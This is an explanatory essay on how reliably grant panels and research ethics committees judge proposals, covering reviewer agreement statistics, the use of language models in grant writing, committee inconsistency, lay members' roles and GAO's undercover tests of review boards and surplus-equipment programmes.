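*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) tested the importance of the text more directly, through a field experiment in a Dutch Research Council competition for early-career grants of 800,000 euros each. A random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text made no detectable difference to how the panellists ranked the applicants.

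If credentials outweigh text to this extent, most of the wording in a long proposal has little chance of changing the result. Impressive vocabulary could not make up for a weak record and might be unnecessary with a strong one. This would be only partly reassuring, because a CV can also work as an authority cue, and a panel that reaches the same ranking without reading the methods gets little protection from them.

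The null result has limits, though. The panellists with the short version still read a paragraph by the applicant, which may have contained the most persuasive language in the proposal. They were also ranking promising scientists, and might have needed the full text if asked to find a flaw or a hazard. There may also have been a difference that the study did not detect.

The Gates Foundation's reviewers did not see CVs. This may be one reason word choice was so closely related to their scores, although the two competitions differed in many other ways. If it is a reason, hiding applicants' names to reduce the influence of reputation may increase the influence of style.

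### How much reviewers agree

The effect of wording is easier to interpret if one knows how much reviewers disagree anyway. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications in a close imitation of the NIH process. They did not agree at all on which applications were better, in either their scores or their written critiques. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into scores, but two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses might give quite different scores.

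All 25 applications had won NIH funding, so they were all good, and the result does not prove that peer review is arbitrary, though some people have cited it as proof. Researchers usually measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that if all the applications are about equally good, reliability falls towards zero even with competent reviewers, because there is little difference to detect. With so few reviews, an estimate of exactly zero can also occur when the true value is higher. For the 25 applications, the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.14. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in two sets of applications that covered the full range of quality, one of them from NIH.

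Reliability improves when a funder averages several reviews. If one review has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviews has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, estimated the reliability of a single review in one biomedical programme at 0.37. The average of three such reviews has a reliability of 0.64, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

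The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the average score from 0.50 to 0.65. To raise the reliability of the average score to 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers for each application instead of the four or so they had.

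Reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Experts may notice more things to argue about, or they may receive the most complicated applications. Adding specialists to a panel may protect it from misused vocabulary without increasing agreement among its members.

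Low reliability leads to false approvals, meaning funded proposals that are not among the best. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) estimates the share of wrongly chosen winners in several real competitions. In the worst case, where each proposal had two reviewers with a reliability of 0.14 and only 5 percent of proposals won, the estimate is 75 percent, compared with 95 percent for a lottery. With more than four reviewers, a reliability of 0.37 and funding for 51 percent of proposals, it falls to 18 percent.

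Discussion makes a panel look more consistent, but different panels can still reach different conclusions about the same applications. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the members of each panel had discussed the applications and persuaded each other, agreement within panels rose to 0.67. Agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, about what chance would produce.

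Reviewers agree more easily about bad proposals than good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compares pairs of reviewers' judgments of whether a proposal was good enough to fund. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones, and expertise made almost no difference. So a panel is probably better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among good ones.

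This noise makes the effects of wording hard to detect in a single competition, which is another reason to be cautious about the Dutch result. It also means that small effects, like that of the nonsense equation, could decide between good proposals with similar scores.

### Proposals written with language models

Since 2023, many applicants have had help from language models. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5,700 confidential submissions to NIH and NSF from two large US universities, along with 131,000 public awards. The submissions included unsuccessful ones, which funders rarely release. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported the findings in August, when the study appeared in a journal.

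Qian and colleagues estimated what fraction of the sentences in newer abstracts a language model had written or changed. They based the estimates on how word frequencies changed when a model rewrote abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimates were stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. From 2023 on, abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a language model and one with an estimated 10 to 15 percent of sentences affected.

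At NIH, proposals with more signs of language-model use were more likely to be funded. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. The researchers compared proposals by the same scientist, so better scientists using more AI cannot alone explain the difference. The relationship at NSF was not significant, but the sample contained only about 1,600 NSF submissions, compared with 4,100 for NIH, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect.

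It isn't clear that NIH reviewers were responding to the writing. Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. To check whether this similarity was only stylistic, Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with versions rewritten by a model and found them almost equally distinctive. So the newer proposals probably contained more conventional ideas, and reviewers may have preferred those. Scientists may also use language models more for their safer projects. The researchers describe their results as correlations and do not claim that AI caused the higher success rate.

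In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian said that, as far as the team knew, both agencies relied on human peer review. Qian guessed that NIH rewards feasible projects that will yield several papers, and that language models help applicants fit this pattern. The NIH grants with more AI involvement did lead to about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two, but to no detectable increase in highly cited ones.

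The abstracts with more AI involvement were also harder to read. An applicant can use a language model to give a proposal all three properties discussed here, including accurate specialist terms, without being able to produce them alone. Fluent specialist prose is therefore a weaker sign of competence than it used to be.

Suppose there are 100 competent applicants and 100 incompetent ones. In the past, perhaps 80 of the competent applicants could write a fluent technical proposal, but only 20 of the others could, because learning to write that way took years of working in the field. A reviewer who saw a fluent proposal could then be 80 percent confident that the applicant was competent. If everyone can use a language model, and 95 of the competent applicants and 80 of the others submit fluent proposals, the reviewer should be only 54 percent confident, even though the applicants are as competent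 as before.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet measured how much the real figure has fallen. Qian and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' competence, and most applicants from two large research universities presumably know their subject. The change would matter more for an organization that receives proposals from strangers.

Reviewers also have less reason now to assume that an applicant's jargon fills a gap in the proposal. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, but it still allows limited AI help, which may be enough to make the prose fluent. Reviewers who stop trusting the prose may rely more on reputation, even though NIH has been trying to discourage this. Or they could ask for things that are harder to generate, such as pilot data or answers to unexpected questions.

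## Ethics committees: repeated reviews, interviews and observation

Grant panels mostly judge merit, but ethics committees must also look for danger. Researchers have tested how consistently they do this by giving the same application to many committees and comparing the results. Others have interviewed members and sat in on meetings to learn who understands the protocol and who keeps quiet.

### One application, many committees

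In England, the Health Research Authority oversees the committees that review research in the National Health Service. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how the authority compares these committees through exercises called Shared Ethical Debate. The authority takes a real application that has already been reviewed, sends it to around 20 committees with the researchers' permission, and collects the minutes of their meetings.

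Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises. One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine against recurrent urinary infections, and the other for a study of "safer sleep boxes" for babies who share a bed with their parents. They also analysed a "mystery shopper" exercise by Gale and colleagues, who had presented a trial to 12 committees without telling them it was part of a comparison. The trial was about whether to withhold feeds from premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion, and would enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

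Trace and Kolstoe grouped similar comments in the minutes into themes, such as whether participants would understand the limits of confidentiality. They did not distinguish favourable comments from critical ones. The herbal medicine exercise produced 315 comments and 130 themes. If at least half of the committees raised a theme, it counted as a "top theme". (The paper says more than half, but its list includes themes at exactly half.) A committee's consistency score is the share of its themes that were top themes:

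$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{top themes the committee raised}}{\text{all themes the committee raised}}$$

A committee that raised only top themes would score 1, and one that raised none of them would score 0.

| Study | Committees | Top themes | Average score | Committees that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 8 | 0.23 | 6 |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 14 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Premature babies | 12 | 7 | 0.32 | 3 |

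In the herbal medicine exercise, fewer than a quarter of the themes in a typical committee's minutes also appeared in most of the other committees' minutes. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

The score is a poor measure of a review's quality, though. One committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes about the sleep boxes but scored only 0.33 because it also raised 26 other themes. The highest score, 0.60, went to a committee that raised six top themes about the premature babies and only four others. A committee would score lower for raising a serious hazard that every other committee had missed. Many of the rarer themes were minor, however. In the herbal medicine exercise, most were administrative points, such as requests to clarify the participant information sheet.

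The counts for particular themes are more informative. Ten of the 15 committees commented on the danger that patients' infections would get worse or that the trial would miss side effects. The other five recorded nothing about it, and the minutes do not show whether they were satisfied with what the application said on the subject or had not thought about it.

The committees also reached different decisions, and Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions led some to refuse and others to ask for changes. In the first two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, so some refusals might have become approvals in a normal review. In the mystery shopper exercise, where they could question the researchers, one committee approved the trial outright, one refused it outright, and ten asked for a written response, after which eight approved it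 and two refused. (These figures come from the paper's results section. Its discussion section gives a different account.) All three committees that refused considered opt-out consent unethical. A layperson can understand that objection as well as a doctor can, so technical language probably had little to do with this disagreement.

In each exercise, all the committees read the same application, so differences in wording cannot explain why they disagreed. A difficult passage might still have confused some committees more than others.

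Committees in Germany seem to have agreed much more. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (2015), Kästner, Behre and colleagues describe submitting two studies to 34 German committees and one Austrian one. One study tested children with unexplained pain for a rare inherited disease, and the other compared a device for removing clots from stroke patients' arteries with medical treatment alone. No committee objected to either study, although decisions took from 0 to 130 days.

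But these reviews were not independent. The researchers first obtained approval from the committee at the coordinating hospital and then sent the application, with that approval, to the rest. The two coordinating committees asked for 19 and 15 changes. No later committee asked for more than ten, and four accepted the earlier decision without doing their own review. The first committees may have already fixed the main problems, or later committees may have deferred to their approval. Committees requested 65 changes to the consent documents, of which 23 concerned readability and grammar and only two concerned the risks of the procedure.

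In the United States, the sociologist Laura Stark gave 18 IRBs a hypothetical proposal for a study of whether companies screen out ex-convicts on the basis of race, and received "very different" responses. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Stark attributed this to the many ways members can interpret the rules. She also questioned whether attention to detail in written documents is a good way to judge a researcher's trustworthiness. An applicant who writes carefully may also be careful with patients, but a polished document could be the work of a hired proofreader.

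Inconsistency is a bigger problem if applicants can choose their committee. In *Experiences of research ethics committee members and scientists* (Ssali, Poland and Seeley, 2020), members of a Ugandan ethics committee said that outside collaborators, when asked for changes, had occasionally taken the study to a different board for a more favourable review.

### Dependence on the lead reviewer

An English committee considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting, which leaves roughly 45 minutes for each. Committees cope by having one or two lead reviewers read the application most closely and introduce it to the others. *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* (Sidaway, Collett and Kolstoe, 2023) reports on a consultation with 151 members at three training days, where several groups described the lead reviewer and the chair as important in reaching a decision. Note-takers, mostly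 the Health Research Authority's own staff, summarised the group discussions, so the evidence may miss some complaints.

In *IRB: Ethics & Human Research*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues reported on recordings of meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centres with the most NIH funding. The primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to discussions of protocols, but the other members did not. The researchers suggest that smaller boards might do the job equally well.

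This division of labour makes sense when the lead reviewer knows the field. A neurologist can warn the others that a "washout" means taking epilepsy patients off their medicine. But if the lead reviewer is a dermatologist who overlooks the word, the members who rely on the summary may never learn of the danger.

Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB in the US, thinks this kind of mistake is common. In Kusterbeck (2025), *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, he attributes most inconsistencies between boards to people who think they can review a protocol whose science they don't understand. This is one chair's opinion, but it suggests that boards need to worry about experts reviewing outside their own fields as well as laypeople.

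### What lay members contribute

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on ethics committees and what they know. Many countries require committees to include lay members, but their rules seldom make clear what these members should add. Committees recruit lay members unsystematically, and some are retired doctors or scientists, or have close ties to the university whose research they review.

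*Institutional Review Board Community Members* (Klitzman, 2012) draws on interviews with 46 people who ran or served on American IRBs. One board's "community members" included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. Such people may understand more of the protocol than the average patient, but they are less likely to notice what the average patient would find strange.

Many lay members concentrate on the consent form, the document that explains the study to participants. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* found that nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists surveyed considered this their main duty. In *A blank check or a global public good*, community members in Colombia said they read only the consent form and stay out of discussions of the protocol. Tumilty and colleagues report that lay members generally rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the protocol.

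Lay members therefore often see the applicant's plain-language version of the protocol. They may be the first to object if the consent form says that patients will stop taking their seizure medicine for four weeks, but they are unlikely to find out if the form leaves this out.

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* and found that community members rarely served as primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. Even as secondary reviewers, they were less active than their colleagues. They participated much more in discussing applications they had not been assigned, where they talked more than other members about what the consent form should disclose. Asking a question about someone else's summary may be easier than presenting a technical study.

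Some indirect evidence suggests that laypeople are more cautious about risk. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated the risks of typical research higher than federal regulations would. But these people were potential research subjects who had not served on a committee, and their higher ratings were not necessarily more accurate. Lay members would improve a committee's judgement only if they were especially worried about the studies that were dangerous. If they rated every study as riskier, the committee would wrongly approve fewer studies but wrongly refuse more.

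### Questions that people don't ask

Klitzman describes an earlier survey of 32 IRB members who were non-scientists or unaffiliated. Although 72 percent held advanced degrees, 88 percent had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the board's scientists. One longtime administrator who was neither a scientist nor a physician told Klitzman, "sometimes I think my questions are stupid."

The clearest account of jargon keeping people from asking questions comes from groups that run and supervise trials after approval. Coulman, Nicholson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and optimising patient and public involvement in trial oversight*, observed 14 meetings of such groups in eight British trials and interviewed 52 people. Only three interviewees were public contributors, the patients or laypeople whom researchers invite to take part in oversight. One had been too shy at first to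 ask what the technical terms meant, and was later embarrassed to ask because the group had been using them for so long: "I didn't like to say, 'Just a minute, what does that mean?'"

So a question not asked at the first meeting may never be asked. An ethics committee has even less time, since it may discuss a study only once. But its members see many studies and may learn common terms such as "randomisation" within a few months.

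Public contributors said little at three of the six meetings they attended, and nobody encouraged them to say more. But at another trial's meetings, they asked about data collection and changes to the protocol. Contributors sometimes caught an expert's mistake by asking a simple question. When one asked whether something would apply to all "arms" of a trial (the groups that receive different treatments), the chief investigator apologised for speaking unclearly and said it would apply to all stages.

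Members of English ethics committees value such questions too. According to notes from one discussion group, a lay member could ask "an obvious question" that everyone else had overlooked or whose answer they had taken for granted.

Coulman and colleagues saw senior researchers at two meetings stop to check that public contributors had followed the discussion and explain anything they hadn't understood. One trial manager offered new members a separate call after a crowded meeting. A statistician said chairs should ask quieter members directly for their views. But in one trial, where meetings often ran late, the chair skipped the patient representative's report. Coulman and colleagues did not compare groups that used these practices with groups that didn't, so their findings don't prove that the chairs' efforts led to better decisions.

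Harter's board invites the investigator to the meeting, summarises the protocol and asks, "This is our reading of it. What did we get wrong?" This method doesn't depend on anyone admitting ignorance. It resembles the exercise in which Cruz and Lombrozo had people explain a text in their own words, but here someone who can correct a misunderstanding hears the explanation. It works less well against an applicant who wants to mislead the board, because they can confirm a mistake that makes the study look safe. Harter also says that the method slows meetings down and that boards with many more protocols would find it hard to use.

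### More lay members, more specialists or a separate scientific review

Adding lay members might make it easier for them to speak up. Coulman and colleagues' interviewees recommended having two public contributors in a group so that they could support each other. In *IRBs may be less effective if policies fail to address psychological dynamics*, an interviewee who had seen scientists bully other members proposed that community members make up at least a quarter of every IRB. English committees must already have at least a third lay members, yet the herbal medicine exercise shows that they still disagree a great deal. The American recordings also suggest that an extra member may add little to the discussion unless the chair asks for that person's opinion.

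A requirement to include lay members can also fail in practice. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* (Kudaibergenova and Jain, 2026) found no sign of lay members on the panels that reviewed 138 applications, although the committee's procedures required them. The panels rejected none of the applications. The lack of rejections can't be attributed to the missing lay members, because the German committees rejected nothing either, and the Kyrgyz records do not identify about half of the panel members.

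The case for more specialists is strongest in new or complicated fields. Most of the studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed did not find a general shortage of scientific expertise, but many found gaps in areas such as neuroscience and data science. However, scientists already dominate many discussions, and adding more could make lay members even quieter. A committee can instead consult an outside expert. For example, one IRB waited for advice from legal and privacy experts before deciding on a study that would film babies in their cribs. Committees that consult outside experts find them helpful, but nobody knows how often committees do this. Committees also have to realise that they need help, which is difficult if jargon has given them the impression that they understand.

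A third proposal is to have scientists review the study before the ethics committee sees it. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the written procedures of American IRBs tell members how to assess a study's scientific merit. Kusterbeck reports that 53 percent of the materials mentioned reducing bias, and only 10 percent mentioned controlling for confounders, outside factors that could produce a misleading result. Michael Wilkes, one of the researchers, says that frequently "no one is examining the science". The written procedures don't prove this, because members may check more than the documents require. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, observers of 104 protocol reviews at large American medical institutions often saw boards criticise a study's design, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits.

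A separate scientific review could also clarify who is responsible for what. Some English members were unsure how much of the science to examine themselves and how much to leave to the medicines regulator. But ethics and science are hard to separate, since a badly designed trial exposes people to risk for nothing. An ethics committee might also review a study too lightly once scientists have approved it. Harter says that some local boards may assume a study is ethical because a central one has approved it, and the four committees that accepted an earlier decision in Kästner's comparison did no review of their own.

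These remedies fail in different ways, so they could work better together. If a scientific review had to state the main hazards in plain words, lay members could also ask about those hazards, not just the consent form. Nobody has tested this. To find out whether lay members are being heard, Rosenfeld suggests that boards check minutes or recordings for voices that are always absent, or survey members regularly.

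### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to write two versions of a protocol, one technical and one plain, with the same facts, and send each to a random half of a group of ethics committees. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although researchers have studied committees extensively. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 61 publications just on variation between committees.

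Experiments on the wording of consent forms have tested potential participants rather than ethics committees. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* randomly assigned sites to a short or a standard form, but only after the local committees had approved both. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* surveyed people on Mechanical Turk. In 2009, investigators sent a fictitious study to three IRBs, but they did not test a plainer version for comparison.

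One obstacle to measuring the effect of technical language is that committees already disagree so much. Suppose 40 percent of committees would refuse the plain version, about the share that refused the herbal medicine trial, and technical language would cut this to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large effect, researchers would need about 80 committees for each version, or 160 in total, and England had 67. Fewer would be enough if each committee reviewed several protocols, some plain and some technical, or if researchers counted how many committees noticed a particular hazard that most would catch in the plain version.

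Researchers may also find it difficult to get permission to observe IRB meetings. Klitzman has heard that some IRBs require the consent of every board member, every investigator whose study is under discussion and every funder.

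## Undercover tests with fictitious proposals and buyers

Undercover investigators can recognise a false approval because they write the proposal themselves, designing it so that a careful reviewer would stop it. GAO tested three American IRBs this way in 2008. A House subcommittee requested the test after learning that another board had let a drug trial continue without investigating reports of fraud.

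### An invented surgical gel

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told the subcommittee how investigators with no medical expertise set up a company whose only premises were a mailbox and invented a product that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. The hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), describes the proposed procedure. At the end of an abdominal operation, a litre of a gel called Adhesiabloc would be poured in. The gel was meant to prevent adhesions, bands of scar tissue that can make organs stick together. Surgeons would operate again 20 weeks later to see whether it had worked.

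The investigators adapted the protocol for a real product, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn from the market after deaths and infections. They changed most of the details and made up the ingredients. The new protocol used the vocabulary of a real one, with "pilot study of safety and efficacy" in its title, but they deliberately left parts of it vague. It described a 2.5 percent gel without identifying the other 97.5 percent. It also omitted who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would put the gel into the patients. It mentioned earlier animal tests but gave no results.

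To go with the protocol, the investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for an imaginary researcher. They also falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale because it was substantially equivalent to a device on the market. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices, but the false clearance relabelled it as a product that didn't need a risk assessment.

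### One approval and two rejections

Coast IRB, a for-profit board in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes, which Kutz showed to the subcommittee, called the gel "probably very safe" and stated that "risk assessment is not required", because the board had accepted the claim about FDA clearance. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. One doctor on the board asked whether the claim was accurate, but nobody contacted the FDA, and the doctor told the other members by email that the answer would not change the recommendation.

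The chair voted for the study without reading the whole protocol. She relied on the doctor who had reviewed it most closely, a gynaecologist who also chaired a hospital's review board. Researchers have observed the same dependence on a lead reviewer at other ethics committees, and here the lead reviewer was working in his own field. According to Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, the doctor knew of a similar product that surgeons used in similar amounts. If so, the doctor may have filled the gaps in the protocol with what he knew about that other product. Experts can apparently overlook missing steps even when they know the terms, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers did when they assumed that unfamiliar words supplied those steps.

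Before giving final approval, Coast asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. The investigators rewrote the form in plainer language, using medical information they found online, but the board learned nothing more about the gel.

The manager of the second board called the protocol "awful" and didn't think it worth sending to the members. She worried that the gel could cause infection or even sepsis. Her board noted that the protocol gave no evidence of quality control for sterility, and it asked for the results of the animal tests.

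The third board asked who manufactured the gel, where the operations would take place and whether the surgeons had read the protocol and agreed to it. It also asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record the incision lines. One member, who claimed 15 years' experience on the board, called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the vote against it was unanimous.

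A reviewer at one of these two boards also called the experimental design the most complicated they had ever seen. The complexity made this reviewer suspicious, though one might have expected it to impress them, given the experiments with jargon.

### Requests that an impostor could not meet

The investigators then withdrew the protocol from the two boards. Kutz explained that fabricating the documents would have taken extensive time and research, and more technical knowledge than the investigators had.

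A real company could have answered in a few minutes by sending copies of documents it already had. If it had tested the gel on rabbits, it would have a report saying how many animals received each dose, how many fell ill and what their tissues looked like afterwards. It would also have a diagram of the incisions, which it would need to know where to look during the second operation. An impostor would have to invent all this in enough detail to satisfy a surgeon, and keep the invented results consistent with each other and with the protocol.

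An impostor could meet Coast's request for a simpler consent form as easily as a real company could. It could also supply credentials as easily, since the investigators could forge a CV and a licence with ordinary equipment. None of the three boards questioned these documents, although the licence was dated 1990 and Virginia, the state named on it, required doctors to renew their licences every two years.

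The stricter boards turned down the study believing it was real and dangerous, without discovering that the company was fake. They would presumably have treated an honest but careless company the same way. Asking for the underlying evidence was useful even though the reviewers did not suspect fraud. This is an advantage for a review body, because most applicants are honest and reviewers will seldom be suspicious.

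A more patient or knowledgeable impostor might have fabricated convincing results from animal tests, and a language model would now make that easier. A board could guard against this by getting the results directly from the laboratory that did the tests. The board would also need someone who could tell whether the results showed that the gel was safe.

### Registration without checks

GAO also invented an IRB and registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The investigators gave its location as "Chetesville, Arizona" and named a three-legged dog called Trooper as its president. HHS issued a registration number and added the board to its public directory.

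They then applied to HHS for an assurance on behalf of the fake device company. An assurance is an institution's written commitment to follow the federal rules on human subjects, and institutions need one before they can receive federal money for such research. The application has to name a registered IRB. The investigators named their own, and HHS approved the application.

The law required HHS to consider whether the named IRB was adequate, but officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information submitted was true. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten per employee each working day. The officials said more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff.

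Jerry Menikoff, who directed the responsible office, gave a reason for this at the hearing. Officials had once examined assurances more closely, but they spent much of their effort confirming details such as whether a board that reviewed medical studies had a doctor or two on it. In 1998, the department's inspector general recommended a simpler system. Menikoff compared the resulting register to a phone book and said that a listing was not an endorsement.

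The investigators put the assurance number on the fake company's website, and representatives of one of the boards that rejected the gel told GAO that the number had made the company more credible. The investigators also advertised their fake IRB as "HHS approved" and promised fast reviews. Five real companies inquired about its services, and a sixth sent it a protocol, asking it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. According to House Committee on Energy and Commerce records, a research coordinator said the fake IRB was chosen for its low price and quick turnaround. GAO declined the work and destroyed the documents.

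In this way, an approval that one office gave without checking served as a credential at the next. The board that mentioned the number still rejected the gel, but Coast's board used the false FDA clearance as a reason to skip the risk assessment.

Officials also tended to assume that somebody else would catch a fake. HHS expected liars to be caught when they applied for federal funding, and Menikoff argued that the scientists who review grants would have stopped this study. GAO hadn't tested that, because a fake application might have taken money from a real one. Joanne Less, an FDA official, pointed out that the company would have needed permission from the FDA as well as an IRB before starting the trial. This is a fair objection to GAO's statement that a real company could have gone ahead after Coast's approval. But when members of Congress pressed her, Less acknowledged that the FDA wouldn't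 necessarily know if a company failed to apply, so that safeguard also depended on the applicant's honesty.

### Coast's defence and the response in Congress

Dueber told the subcommittee that the government had deceived his company with forged documents. Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that he called the test an "elaborate scheme" and complained of more than $100,000 in costs and at least five layoffs. He said no real sponsor had ever defrauded Coast and that the regulations did not require it to verify licences or FDA clearances. Coast had since changed its procedures to verify both.

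Coast's mistake was to approve a litre of gel without knowing what most of it was, and so without enough information to judge its safety. The forgeries don't explain that mistake, though they do excuse part of what happened, since the other two boards also missed the false licence. Dueber maintained that the gel was safe and produced a toxicologist's report, dated the day before the hearing, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But the protocol never named most of the ingredients. GAO had not established that the gel was dangerous or verified the other boards' medical objections.

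Checking would not have taken long. When the subcommittee asked for documents about four months after the approval, Coast's staff took three or four hours to work out that the company, its phone numbers and the licence were all fake.

Members of both parties criticised Coast and the two agencies, and several called for legislation. One bill to reform the oversight of human research had already been introduced in six sessions of Congress. New rules due that July would require more IRBs to register, but Joe Barton, a Republican from Texas, doubted they would solve the problems GAO had found. His doubt seems justified, because the fake IRB had registered without trouble.

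The FDA acted within three weeks, announcing in *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) that Coast had agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and add no new subjects to existing ones. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that Coast had insisted it followed the regulations, but that the FDA concluded Coast had broken several of them in approving the fake study. Coast shut down later that month and planned to transfer about 300 active trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009).

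### Fictitious buyers of controlled goods

GAO has used the same method on sensitive equipment. For *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), its investigators used a front company and false identities to buy military and dual-use items, including night-vision scopes and guided-missile parts, from American sellers. Working with foreign law-enforcement officials, they also sent dummy versions of some items abroad without detection.

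Kutz (2009) explained in *Military and Dual-Use Technology* that a company selling these goods within the United States had no legal duty to investigate the buyer, although it could be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the buyer meant to export the goods. The fake company became a certified distributor of one night-vision device, which gave it access to unlimited quantities. The investigators never applied for an export licence, so the test did not measure how well licensing officials read applications, but it did show that a buyer could avoid those officials altogether.

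The Defense Logistics Agency runs a programme that gives surplus military equipment to police forces and other law-enforcement agencies. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes how investigators invented a federal agency, got past a reviewer to join the programme, and obtained more than 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million. The items included night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs that someone could have made lethal with commercially available parts.

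Programme staff read the application closely enough to recommend changes by email. But they never spoke to anyone at the supposed agency or its headquarters to confirm that it existed, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017). Like Coast with its consent form, they helped the applicant improve the paperwork without finding out whether it was true. The programme's approval then helped the investigators get into the warehouses, and at two of the three sites nobody asked the person collecting the goods for valid identification.

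After this test, the Defense Logistics Agency required every participating federal agency to appoint a coordinator, with written authorisation from a senior executive, and to sign a memorandum of understanding. Meeting these requirements would be harder for an invented agency than correcting a form. Between December 2017 and March 2018, the logistics agency's own inspector general ran seven more tests and judged the changes effective. Repeating the test was a good idea, but seven is a small sample. Even if the programme had stopped all seven attempts, it could still have been missing up to a third of such attempts.

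### How far the results go

A single fictitious proposal or buyer that gets through proves that screening can fail. Undercover tests can also show where it failed, because the investigators know which statements are false and can see who accepted them. GAO could point to the FDA database that Coast didn't search and the phone call that the surplus programme didn't make. Such omissions would be hard to find in an audit of ordinary files, because auditors can't tell a forged licence from a real one without checking it.

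The tests cannot establish how common these failures are, and Kutz told the subcommittee that he could not say whether the successes were "isolated cases or the tip of the iceberg". Even if GAO had picked its three IRBs at random, one approval out of three would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 percent. But the investigators searched online for independent boards and chose three whose initial paperwork seemed less burdensome than others'. Coast had also attracted their attention with a coupon for a free review. Choosing boards this way was reasonable for finding weak points, and a dishonest company might do the same, but it probably made an approval more likely.

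Dueber reasonably asked why GAO had not tested 40 or 50 boards. If 17 out of 50 randomly chosen boards had approved the gel, the plausible range for the approval rate across all boards would have narrowed to roughly 20 to 50 percent. The 2017 test is even less informative about frequency, because it involved one fake agency in a programme that had more than 8,600 participants, according to Stars and Stripes.

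People who knew the industry disagreed about how unusual Coast was. Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* quotes the medical director of another independent board, who called it "completely ridiculous" that Coast had missed the problems and rejected the idea that it was typical. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who had also worked for an independent board, said that some boards were very careful while others offered a quick turnaround and took applicants at their word. Coast's records suggest that approving the gel was not an isolated lapse. Documents it gave the subcommittee covered 356 protocols over five years, and the board had approved all of them, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber replied that these records were incomplete and that later audits had reversed some approvals.

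GAO also did not send the boards a genuine proposal for comparison, so it could measure only false approvals. A board that refused everything would have passed the test. The two stricter boards may be good at telling safe studies from dangerous ones, or they may demand more from every applicant.

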